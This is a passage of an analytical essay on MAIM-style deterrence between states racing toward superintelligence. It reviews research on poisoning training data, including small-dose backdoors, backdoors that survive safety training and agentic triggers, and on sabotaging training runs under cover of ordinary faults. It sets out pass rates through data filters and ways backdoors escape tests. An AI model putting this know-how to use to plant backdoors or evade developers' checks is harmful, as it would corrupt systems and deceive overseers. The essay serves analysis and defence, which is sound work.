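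The most promising answer is for states to use covert attacks to delay a rival and open threats against its data centres to deter it. This fits the public case that Hendrycks and Schmidt made for MAIM. Their TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published the week the paper came out, calls on the United States to make clear that a destabilising AI project will provoke retaliation. It also calls for better surveillance and more capacity for cyberattack, which a state could use for either purpose.

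The two jobs can conflict, though. A threat works by giving the rival a choice between stopping and suffering an attack. If the rival discovers that someone has been corrupting its training runs, including those that stayed well short of the red line, it learns that restraint doesn't protect it. To keep the threat credible, a state would have to save its covert attacks for projects that crossed the line, or at least be very sure that nobody would discover the others.

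The little available evidence suggests that states would not be so disciplined. Abecassis writes that in the tabletop exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. He calls this dynamic stable, and he had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halted development. These are games, and he admits the sample is limited. Still, the players accepted covert sabotage as routine, which is roughly what one would expect if it delays rivals without deterring them.

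### Whether rivals can see enough to know when to strike

Deterrence also fails if the state making the threat can't tell when the rival has crossed the line. Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in an August 2025 article for the online magazine AI Frontiers. He thinks MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips and watching data centres, when new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data might matter just as much. His example is R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. It cost far less to develop than leading American models, and it surprised senior American officials and many AI developers.

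Arnold expects progress to come in bursts that may be too fast for spies to report and governments to act on. Work is also spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States when he wrote, so foreign intelligence services have a lot to watch. Watching is itself provocative, because a spy who can follow a rival's progress can usually also steal its secrets.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and set off an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. Arnold worries most that each side would know how uncertain the other was. A government that feared a mistaken attack might attack first.

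Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025. They agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. They also want states to inspect one another's data centres and verify where chips are. They deny that red lines have to be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

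The point about races in general is fair, but it doesn't show that MAIM adds no danger of its own. A government that has publicly promised to attack any recursion will be under pressure to act on ambiguous evidence, if only to keep its promise credible. Mazarr doubts that there will be a clear moment to act, because he expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps. The power-grid comparison doesn't help much with this problem, because a grid failure is obvious at once and only the response is left vague, while the event that would trigger an attack on AI is itself hard to see.

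Inspections would help more, but Abecassis finds the plan to obtain them circular. A state is supposed to win access by threatening to damage a rival's project if it crosses the red line, yet the threat means little until the state can see whether the rival has crossed it. He suggests that states might have to threaten targets other than dangerous AI projects to get inspections, which would mean starting near the top of the escalation ladder to make the lower steps work.

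Uncertainty about whether to attack is a bigger problem for overt destruction than for covert sabotage. A country that bombs a data centre and then learns that it was running a cloud service can't undo the strike or deny that it happened. Corrupting a training run there by mistake would have been a smaller wrong, and might never have been discovered. The milder consequences of a mistake make covert sabotage attractive, but they are also a danger because states will be readier to use it on weak evidence.

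Speed and detailed knowledge matter more for covert degradation than for an overt attack. To launch a missile, a state needs to know where the building is, but to spoil a training run unnoticed, it has to know a good deal about the data, code and people inside, and to have arranged access before the run begins. In AI 2027, most of the acceleration in American research happens in the last eight months of 2027. That period fits Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate and would give an air force ample time, but it would be much tighter for an intelligence service that still had to recruit an insider. A service that already had someone in place could use the same access to watch the project and to sabotage it.

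The inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would mainly support an overt threat, by showing other states where the compute is and what it is being used for. They would be hard to combine with a covert campaign, because a developer that suspected foreign governments of tampering with its training runs would have strong reason to refuse their inspectors.

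## The sceptics' case: neither attack reliably stops a rival

Even if a state decides to attack a rival's AI project, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the attack would work. They point out that nuclear deterrence relies on near certainty. A country that strikes first knows that missiles will come back and that it can't intercept them. By contrast, attacks on AI projects were still theoretical when they wrote, and a determined developer would have several ways to carry on after one.

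### Rebuilding and moving

A developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training to another. Wildeford and Delaney expect this to get easier as developers learn to spread training across several sites. They add that a sufficiently motivated military project might go underground, where hackers and missiles would have trouble reaching it.

Moving a project to a new site helps much more against overt destruction than against covert degradation. The data, code and checkpoints move with the project, along with anything an attacker has hidden in them. Only faults in the old site's chips or power supply stay behind. Wildeford and Delaney say little about hidden attacks except that cyberattacks alone may not completely prevent AI development.

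The number of possible sites matters a great deal to an attacker with missiles. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary from the same month as the MAIM paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr later said that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

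A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article defended MAIM, replying that there are currently few frontier data centres and that their security is terrible. The commenter accepted that doubts about whether an attack would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but saw this as a problem for later. Both sides could be right about the number of targets, since hitting a few sites might stop the current training run, but keeping the developer from starting again elsewhere might take hundreds of strikes.

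The commenter also suggested that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre before its rival finished building it. That seems feasible, since a big excavation is slow and hard to hide. The threat wouldn't help much against a rival that spread its work among ordinary commercial data centres, which look harmless during construction.

Some of the RAND critics want the United States to protect its AI infrastructure in this way. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden it, and have both countries promise not to attack each other's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry more resilient. MAIM's defenders worry that rivals would see some kinds of hardening as a drastic escalation. Dispersal also protects less against sabotage than against missiles. One bug can affect twenty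 sites if they all run the same code, and twenty sites probably employ more people who could plant a bug than one site does.

### Why a doubtful attack makes a weak threat

Rehman and colleagues also question whether a threat of sabotage would change a rival's mind even if the rival believed it. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses essentially as much by halting its AI development as by suffering an attack, because it loses the programme either way. The state may therefore as well continue and hope to avoid that loss.

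A little algebra shows how this objection combines with doubts about whether attacks work. Suppose that superintelligence is worth *V* to a state, that an attack would stop the project with probability *p*, and that a successful attack would also do further harm worth *c*. If the state gives up, it gets nothing. If it carries on, it gains *V* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *c* with probability *p*. Giving up is the better choice only if

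*p* > *V* / (*V* + *c*).

If *c* is zero, as the RAND argument implies, no attack is reliable enough to deter. If *c* is a quarter of *V*, the attack has to work more than 80% of the time. (This leaves out the possibility that the state fears losing control of its own superintelligence, which would lower *V* and make the state easier to deter.)

The objection is stronger against covert attack. A hidden bug leaves the victim's machines working, so *c* is small. Wrecking a data centre destroys very expensive hardware and might start a war, so openly threatening to do it could deter a rival even if the attack was less certain to succeed.

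Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Threats against the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, might push that state towards safer ones, and protecting its project would take resources away from research. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a rival. It is more modest than the original claim that no state would dare to bid for dominance, although Hendrycks and Khoja still think that in practice a state expecting sabotage would hold back.

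The attacker also might not dare to act, which Wildeford and Delaney consider the biggest problem with MAIM's threats. They note that a 2018 American review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. A missile strike on a data centre would be riskier still, because it could look like the start of a nuclear war. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) adds that China's long-range missiles seemingly can't deliver a strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear.

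Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp what superintelligence would mean, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But if vague nuclear threats have helped protect the American power grid from cyberattack, as in their own example, similar threats might protect American data centres. Wildeford and Delaney say the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. The commenter who defended MAIM called such a policy "effective hardening" and thought it plausible but destabilising.

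Fear of retaliation mainly deters overt destruction. It deters a covert attacker only to the extent that the attacker expects the victim to discover the tampering and trace it. Delaney also notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would be far outside accepted behaviour.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney tries to quantify the whole argument by breaking MAIM into three premises and assigning each a probability, given that the earlier ones are true. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads in AI and that China is the attacker.

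| Premise | Delaney's probability | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

He concludes there is about a 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more. That looks too low on his own definitions. His second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of the delay is 42% whether or not the United States then backs down. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China causes the delay *and* the United States gives up trying to get superintelligence alone.

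He may not have applied the definition strictly, though, because his discussion of the third premise, not the second, covers the possibility that attacks fail. The second premise also leaves out the case MAIM's defenders most hope for, in which the United States holds back because it expects an attack and China never has to launch one. The estimate is useful mainly for showing where a fairly sympathetic critic thinks the argument could fail.

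China could fail to stop an American project to build superintelligence in several ways. Influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might not see the danger in time. If it did, it might still hold back because it expected to catch up by stealing the model. Or it might attack and find that the Americans carry on underground or spread their training across many sites. The United States might also ignore China's threats, since many of China's past "final warnings" had few consequences.

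Delaney gives a single total for every kind of attack, from tampering with training runs to nuclear explosions high above the United States. He thinks the explosions could wreck enough electronics to set AI back by years, but he thinks China is far less likely to use the more extreme methods. China is therefore least likely to attempt the overt attack with the best chance of success. He also imagines a partly covert attack, in which China secretly hires American criminals to damage data centres. The destruction would be visible, but China could deny having paid for it.

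His most interesting reply in defence of covert attack is that China might plant backdoors in American models, or just claim that it had, so that the United States couldn't trust them for sensitive work. Moving the project or building it a bunker wouldn't remove that doubt. The United States could finish its model on time and still be afraid to use it for military work, the use China fears most.

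### Better security could leave only missiles

Better security makes covert attack harder, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain in *Against racing to AGI* why it might make the world less safe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) They expect governments to protect frontier projects much better as the stakes rise. Large numbers of AI systems could find and fix bugs, and better surveillance of the sites could expose saboteurs. If cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, a state that wanted to stop its rival could threaten only missile strikes.

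A crisis would be much more dangerous if states had no milder methods than missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that wrongly believes its rival is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. Without milder methods to try first, which would be less likely to start a war, the state has to choose between firing missiles, at the risk of nuclear escalation, and doing nothing.

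The argument is about covert attack becoming impossible, but its conclusion counts against relying on overt attack. It doesn't depend on perfect security everywhere. A single state might see few other ways to ensure its survival if it lost its covert options, or if its hackers could still get in but no longer do enough damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think severe, targeted damage is already difficult, because very few cyberattacks have had a major impact, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers.

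They are less sceptical about the present, writing that developers can't currently prevent either sabotage or missile attacks by a well-resourced state, and that either would probably halt work at a given data centre almost at once. They admit it is unknown whether AI will end up helping hackers or defenders more. They also don't reject deterrence altogether, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war.

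Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the danger. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They propose that states avoid hardening their projects in threatening ways and let others inspect them. Delaney similarly advises anyone who wants MAIM to work not to aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that states can keep using cyberattacks instead of missiles.

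According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, security must then be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for foreign governments to see what is going on and interfere. It is hard to imagine a government choosing to leave its most valuable project open to foreign hackers, and as AI makes criminals better at hacking, there may be no level of security that stops them but lets states in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also asks whether countries could agree on ways to sabotage each other, and what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. This would keep overt destruction possible without missiles, but each country would have to let the other install the means to do it.

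### Small training runs and repeated sabotage

The arguments so far assume that the attacker has a large project to target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that this depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs. If it needs a large pre-training run, other states could sabotage that run relatively easily. If a developer can produce one with a small amount of post-training on a model it already has, other states might get no warning and have great difficulty stopping it.

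Both kinds of attack are less likely to stop a small post-training job than a long pre-training run. A long run gives a bomber a target and a saboteur time to work. A small job could run in any of many buildings and might finish before anyone outside knew about it. Its data is also harder to poison without an insider. A covert attacker has one advantage, because a flaw planted during pre-training might survive into every model the developer builds from the pre-trained one. But the attacker would have to plant the flaw before knowing which model would matter.

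Defenders of MAIM can reply that rivals could attack more than the final training step. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who writes as if they were an author of the MAIM paper, says that other states could also disrupt the months of automated research in an intelligence recursion. The thousands of AI systems doing that research would need a lot of chips, even if their last experiment used little computation.

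That is a good answer if the research takes months. Abecassis of MIRI argues that it could take only days or weeks, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, who disagree with him. The work may also be harder to stop than a pre-training run. AI researchers don't need to stay synchronised as the chips in a training run do, so a developer could probably spread them over many sites and lose only some to a strike. Hidden tampering with the software they all share might do more harm than a strike, unless they found the tampering first.

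Months of research would also give the developer time to recover from a single attack, so the attacker might have to strike repeatedly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the question of whether states could do this, since they might use up their methods while their rivals improve their defences. If each hidden bug delays the victim by two months, a two-year delay takes twelve bugs, and the victim will search harder after each one it finds. A state can keep firing missiles, but each strike gives the victim more reason to disperse its compute or retaliate.

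Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold off superintelligence for some years, until states agree on a more stable arrangement that they can verify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think deterrence could buy time, but they expect better chips and algorithms to keep reducing the need for big data centres during that time. A state that spent those years attacking its rival might end up with fewer ways into the rival's systems and fewer large targets to strike.

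## Can poisoned data make a rival's model worse?

The argument over covert attack has so far rested on the assumption that hidden tampering can delay a rival by weeks or months. Researchers have published enough experiments to check that assumption for data poisoning.

Most of those experiments plant a backdoor. The attacker in such a case usually wants the model to stay good, because a developer might retrain a poor one before anybody had used the trigger. A state that wants to slow a rival down would instead need to make the model worse at ordinary work. Researchers have shown many times that poison can plant a backdoor, but they have studied its effect on general ability much less, and their findings suggest that lowering it would take vastly more poison.

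### How outside text reaches a training run

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available in the open training dataset Dolma 3 and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. An outsider who gets text onto a page that Common Crawl copies therefore has some chance of reaching every model trained on these datasets.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that chance for comments on web pages. They searched 181,857 Common Crawl pages for comment sections. They replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages, not on the live sites, then ran the copies through the cleaning steps used to build Dolma 3.

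| Step | Share that passes this step | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, such as those for length and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

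At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 187,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and think automated commenting could reach that many. Banerjee and Aarne described this approach as "spray and pray". The estimates are rough because some sites block bots and because commercial developers may collect and filter pages differently. Using advertisements instead of comments would fail, because their text doesn't appear in the version of the page that Common Crawl stores.

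Post-training data is mostly private, but developers often get some of it from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

### What 250 documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

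Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models, including all of the two larger sizes, saw about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. For the largest size that meant 260 billion tokens. The other half were all of the two smaller sizes and saw half or twice the usual amount. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

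The measure of damage was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably broken text. Training on 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity after the trigger by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a more than twentyfold difference, but the effect hardly changed.

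Two further experiments gave the same pattern. In one, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a small set of examples) so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

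Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because bigger datasets give an attacker more places to plant text while the number of documents needed stays about the same. This makes older worries about attackers' access to training data look more serious. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning web-scale datasets was practical, for instance by buying expired web addresses that datasets still pointed to. They also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which Souly and colleagues put at about 0.27% of the original Dolma dataset. The Dolma figure seems high, because it implies that Wikipedia made up about 4% of the dataset, whereas Graf and colleagues count it as 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Some of the difference may come from counting tokens instead of documents. Either way, 250 documents is a tiny fraction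 of Wikipedia.

These experiments don't show whether 250 documents would be enough to poison a frontier model. The K2 Team's largest model has about 29 times as many weights as the largest one tested. Anthropic's own summary of the study also limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

### Whether the effect survives later training

Post-training might remove what the model learned from the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues didn't test this with realistic post-training, but they found that more pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the German-language backdoor.

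Earlier studies gave mixed evidence. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data of models with up to 7 billion weights, and a backdoor that made the models output gibberish survived two kinds of post-training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models, but they had planted theirs by fine-tuning finished models.

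Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed the effects of poisoned data into later training, though in smaller models than Souly's. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. With one trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. With a rarer trigger, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, the model did so on 10.5%. Both rates rose with model size.

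The strong result took a lot of poison. Hu and colleagues report that 0.0005% of their dataset was 2,500 documents, so 0.1% was about half a million. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, in a single run with the rarer trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of requests. Ten times as many documents as Souly's team needed for gibberish therefore produced a barely measurable backdoor in a finished agent. (They didn't publish a low-dose test of the more effective trigger, which might have held up better.)

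Graf and colleagues tested a milder kind of poison that needs no trigger. They wrote comments favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often models preferred the promoted company. With 0.1% poisoned data, their largest model, at 1.3 billion weights, preferred it 71.5% of the time after pre-training, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Post-training shrank this gap from 19 points to under 3, about 14% of its original size. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

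Larger models retained Hu's backdoors better but lost more of Graf's bias. The two teams used different models, poison and post-training, so the comparison is loose. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary post-training examples almost never contain a backdoor's trigger and so do little to remove it, whereas a bias that affects ordinary answers is constantly exposed to correction. General damage would be exposed in the same way, which would hinder a saboteur who wants a model to be worse at everything.

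### How much poison lowers general ability

Poison that plants a backdoor seems to do little other harm. After pre-training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the models trained on the more effective poison chose the right first word of a computer command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. These models' training data included half a million poisoned documents.

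Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage directly. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights, adding either gibberish or sudden switches into French. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one with the same design, amount of text and schedule, and compared the perplexity of the two on clean text. If ε is the share of training tokens that is poison, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

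Δ(ε) = *P*(poisoned) / *P*(clean) − 1 ≈ *C* ε^*a*.

Here *C* sets the overall amount of harm, and *a* sets how quickly the harm shrinks when the attacker uses less poison. A tenth of the poison does a tenth of the harm if *a* is 1, and a hundredth if *a* is 2.

Training moves a model's weights towards the point where its loss on clean text is lowest, and the loss curve is nearly flat close to that point. A small amount of poison, ε, shifts the weights in proportion to ε, but the flatness means that the loss rises only in proportion to ε², so we should expect an exponent of 2. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the loss varies smoothly and training reaches the lowest point.

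Their models didn't follow the rule. The fitted exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training. The researchers hypothesize that this happens because models learn a lot from rare examples and developers stop training before the weights settle. In their theory, the exponent starts near 1, then rises during training for larger models and falls for small ones.

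The studies of overall damage used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, so their curves can't give a precise figure for 250 documents. But combining the two kinds of study gives a rough limit. If 250 documents had raised the perplexity of Souly's largest model by just 1%, and harm were proportional to the share of poison, then the share Hu and colleagues used, which was 625 times as large, would have made perplexity more than seven times as high as normal. In fact, their models matched the clean one. Even if harm grew only with the square root of the share, which is a much more favorable assumption for the attacker, perplexity would have risen by 25%, and the benchmarks would probably have shown it. This isn't proof, because the poison and the models differed between the studies, but the limit would hold even if the estimate were off by a lot.

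In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) added noise to training data for translation and language models and found that loss rose predictably as data quality fell, with "robustness to moderate data corruption". In their model, worse data acts like a smaller amount of good data, so a developer can make up for some corruption by training on more text or building a larger model.

### Why cheap backdoors don't mean cheap delay

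The 250-document result suggests that planting a simple backdoor could take little effort, but it does not show that sabotaging a frontier model enough to delay a rival would be as easy.

The 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens, while the K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion. If the poisoned tokens did nothing except take time to process, they would waste about a quarter of a second of a 100-day run. To set the run back ten days, each poisoned token would have to undo the work of about 3.6 million clean ones. Poisoned documents can create a backdoor despite their tiny share of the data because no other training data shows the model how to respond to the trigger. On ordinary text, the poison has to compete with the rest of the training data.

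An attacker could try to add more poison, but making up 0.1% of the K2 Team's data would take about 15 billion tokens. The comments that Graf's team planted averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so the attacker would need about 300 million of them in the final dataset. If 0.13% got through, the attacker would have to try more than 200 billion pages. Poisoning 0.1% of the data left benchmark scores unchanged in Hu and colleagues' tests.

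The attacker could instead choose a trigger that comes up in the rival's own work, so that the model fails on one important subject. Graf and colleagues mention an attack like this, in which a model answers questions on certain topics with nonsense. That would count as covert degradation, and it might need far fewer documents than general damage. But the more often the rival's researchers use the trigger, the more harm it does and the sooner they will notice. Subtle mistakes would go unnoticed for longer than nonsense, but it isn't clear that a few hundred documents could teach a model to make them. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, and they leave open whether poisoning can also plant behaviour that adapts to the situation and lasts as long.

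A few hundred documents could more plausibly delay a rival by months if the rival found them late. Graf's team note that a developer may have to train again from scratch to remove pre-training poison. The delay would come from the developer's decision to start over rather than from any weakness in the model, so an attacker can't count on it. The developer might instead retrain the model a little, monitor it and carry on.

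This evidence suggests that the minor data poisoning AI 2027 forecasts for 2026 would hardly slow anyone down, and Dean's figures for that year imply the same. The evidence doesn't make the forecast itself implausible.

### Copied answers as a way in

Some developers deliberately train on a rival's text through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A company that distills a competitor's model lets the competitor write part of its training data.

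In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic said it had disrupted attacks by seven China-based laboratories, though the news report does not name them all. These counts are Anthropic's own, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that one of the distillation cases involved its most powerful class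 of models.

At 300 tokens each, 151 million exchanges would supply about 45 billion tokens, far more than web comments could and three times what is needed to make up 0.1% of the K2 Team's dataset. A laboratory copying the model would probably also use the answers in post-training, where much less other text would dilute them. Souly's fine-tuning experiments suggest that a few hundred poisoned answers could plant a backdoor at that stage, even among many thousands of clean ones.

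A company that wanted to exploit this would have to know which accounts belonged to the copier. Anthropic says it disrupted the campaigns it found, and a blocked account receives no tainted answers. A company that left the accounts open and gave them worse answers would be degrading the rival's model covertly, without breaking into anything. It would also risk giving bad answers to honest customers it had misidentified. Any change that makes answers less useful for training would affect paying customers too if the company applied it to everyone.

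The copier can run the code it receives, check the mathematics and compare answers from different accounts, which would catch crude errors. It would have more trouble detecting slightly degraded advice or explanations, since those have no single correct answer to check against. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live customer conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. If the customers also saw those replies, they might complain about bad ones long before a training run finished.

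Spoiling the answers may also do less harm than it seems. A laboratory copies a stronger model to save time, so useless answers mostly take away a shortcut. The laboratory ends up slower than it hoped, but not necessarily slower than if it had never copied. To set it back further, the answers would have to make its model worse in a way the laboratory didn't notice during training.

### How developers look for bad data

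A developer can record where each document came from and trust some sources less than others. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what someone has added. After an attack, these records also let the developer find and remove everything from a suspect source. They offer less protection when the source looks trustworthy, such as a Wikipedia article or a web address whose owner has quietly changed.

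Filters are good at removing junk, but developers didn't design most of them to find planted text. Dolma 3's filters score whole documents, so good surrounding text helps a short planted comment get through. In Graf's test, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of page with the original comments. The filters removed most of both, apparently without recognising the poison. They would have to be nearly perfect to stop a backdoor. If 25,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that catches 99% of them, 250 still get through. Filters are a bigger obstacle to an attacker who wants to lower a model's general ability, because they are good at removing large amounts of gibberish or repetitive text.

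Some developers use an AI model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf's team found that rewriting removed cruder poison, made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

Small trial runs let a developer test a batch of data before using it in a full run. They are poor at finding backdoors because a small sample contains too little poison. A 1% sample of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents would include two or three on average, and in Souly's experiments even 100 had no effect. Trial runs should be better at catching general damage, because the sample contains the same share of poison as the whole. Their estimates of that damage can still be misleading, since Halder and colleagues found that it depends on the size of the model and how far training has gone. At the lowest dose, 0.001%, Graf's comments moved the preferences of a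 model with 65 million weights by 3 points, but those of one with 1.3 billion weights by 11.

Held-out tests check the finished model on material kept out of training. They are unlikely to reveal a backdoor to someone who doesn't know the trigger, as Hu's matching benchmark scores show. For backdoors in agents, Hu's team recommend checking each command before the agent runs it, whatever prompted it. Held-out tests are much better at finding general damage, provided that the test material doesn't come from the same tainted source. Halder's team could measure small losses because they trained a second version of every model on clean data, which no developer is likely to do with a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Without that comparison, a developer might overlook a loss of a percent or so, or blame it on the code or settings. A loss large enough to set the developer back by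 months would be much harder to miss.

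## Can altered code or settings spoil a training run unnoticed?

A change to the training code or a hyperparameter can affect every step of the run, so the attacker doesn't have to outweigh trillions of tokens of good data. But making that change requires an insider or a break-in, which is harder than posting a comment on a web page.

Training often continues despite a mistake in the code or settings. Each step moves the weights a little in the direction that should lower the loss. If the learning rate, which sets the size of the move, is too small, the model still improves, but more slowly. Rounding numbers too coarsely makes the direction slightly wrong, but later steps correct some of the error. If badly written code makes chips wait for one another, training produces the same model but takes longer. These mistakes don't necessarily stop the run or produce an error message, but they leave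 the loss somewhat higher or the training slower than it could have been.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an accidental change of settings at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A tool for diagnosing faulty chips removed a setting that kept the chips' clock speed constant. The chips slowed down, and engineers eventually traced the problem to the tool.

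### Ordinary faults as cover

Large training runs break down so often that one more fault attracts little attention. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training, or one every 2.8 hours, and only 47 were planned. It attributed about 78% of the unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble, which leaves roughly 90 with other causes. Training speed also varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat affected the chips, so a planted slowdown of that size would have been hard to detect.

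ByteDance's records are newer and cover many more jobs. Wan and colleagues list about 55,000 incidents from three months of training on the company's platform. Roughly 39,700 came with an error message or another clear sign of the cause. About 6,100 gave no such sign, mostly because the job had hung. Engineers caused the other 9,582 by stopping jobs to change code or data.

Bad hardware and bad code can produce the same symptoms. Wan's team looked at 92 incidents involving a hang, a memory error or an invalid number, all from one month of large jobs. Faulty code or configuration caused 47 of them, and the hardware and its supporting systems caused the other 45.

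Because idle chips are expensive, ByteDance's system often tries quick remedies for a failure, such as replacing suspect machines or restarting, before looking for the cause. Across 19 large jobs, restarting alone fixed 22.7% of failures. A planted fault that came and went might therefore never lead to an investigation.

Most of the faults in these records interrupted the job. A saboteur who wants to cause a long delay in secret needs faults that let the job continue, and the best evidence about such faults comes from defective chips.

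### Wrong answers from faulty chips

Silent data corruption, in which hardware accidentally produces wrong results without reporting an error, shows how much hidden error a training run can absorb. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests by giving wrong answers. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. In pre-training, the loss was nearly identical on the faulty and healthy machines, even as the models' weights drifted apart.

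The team also fine-tuned an existing model to answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the models trained on faulty machines did about as well as the one trained on healthy hardware. On one machine, however, the loss spiked near the end of training and the model scored zero on one test. The errors in these experiments either made little difference to performance or caused obvious damage.

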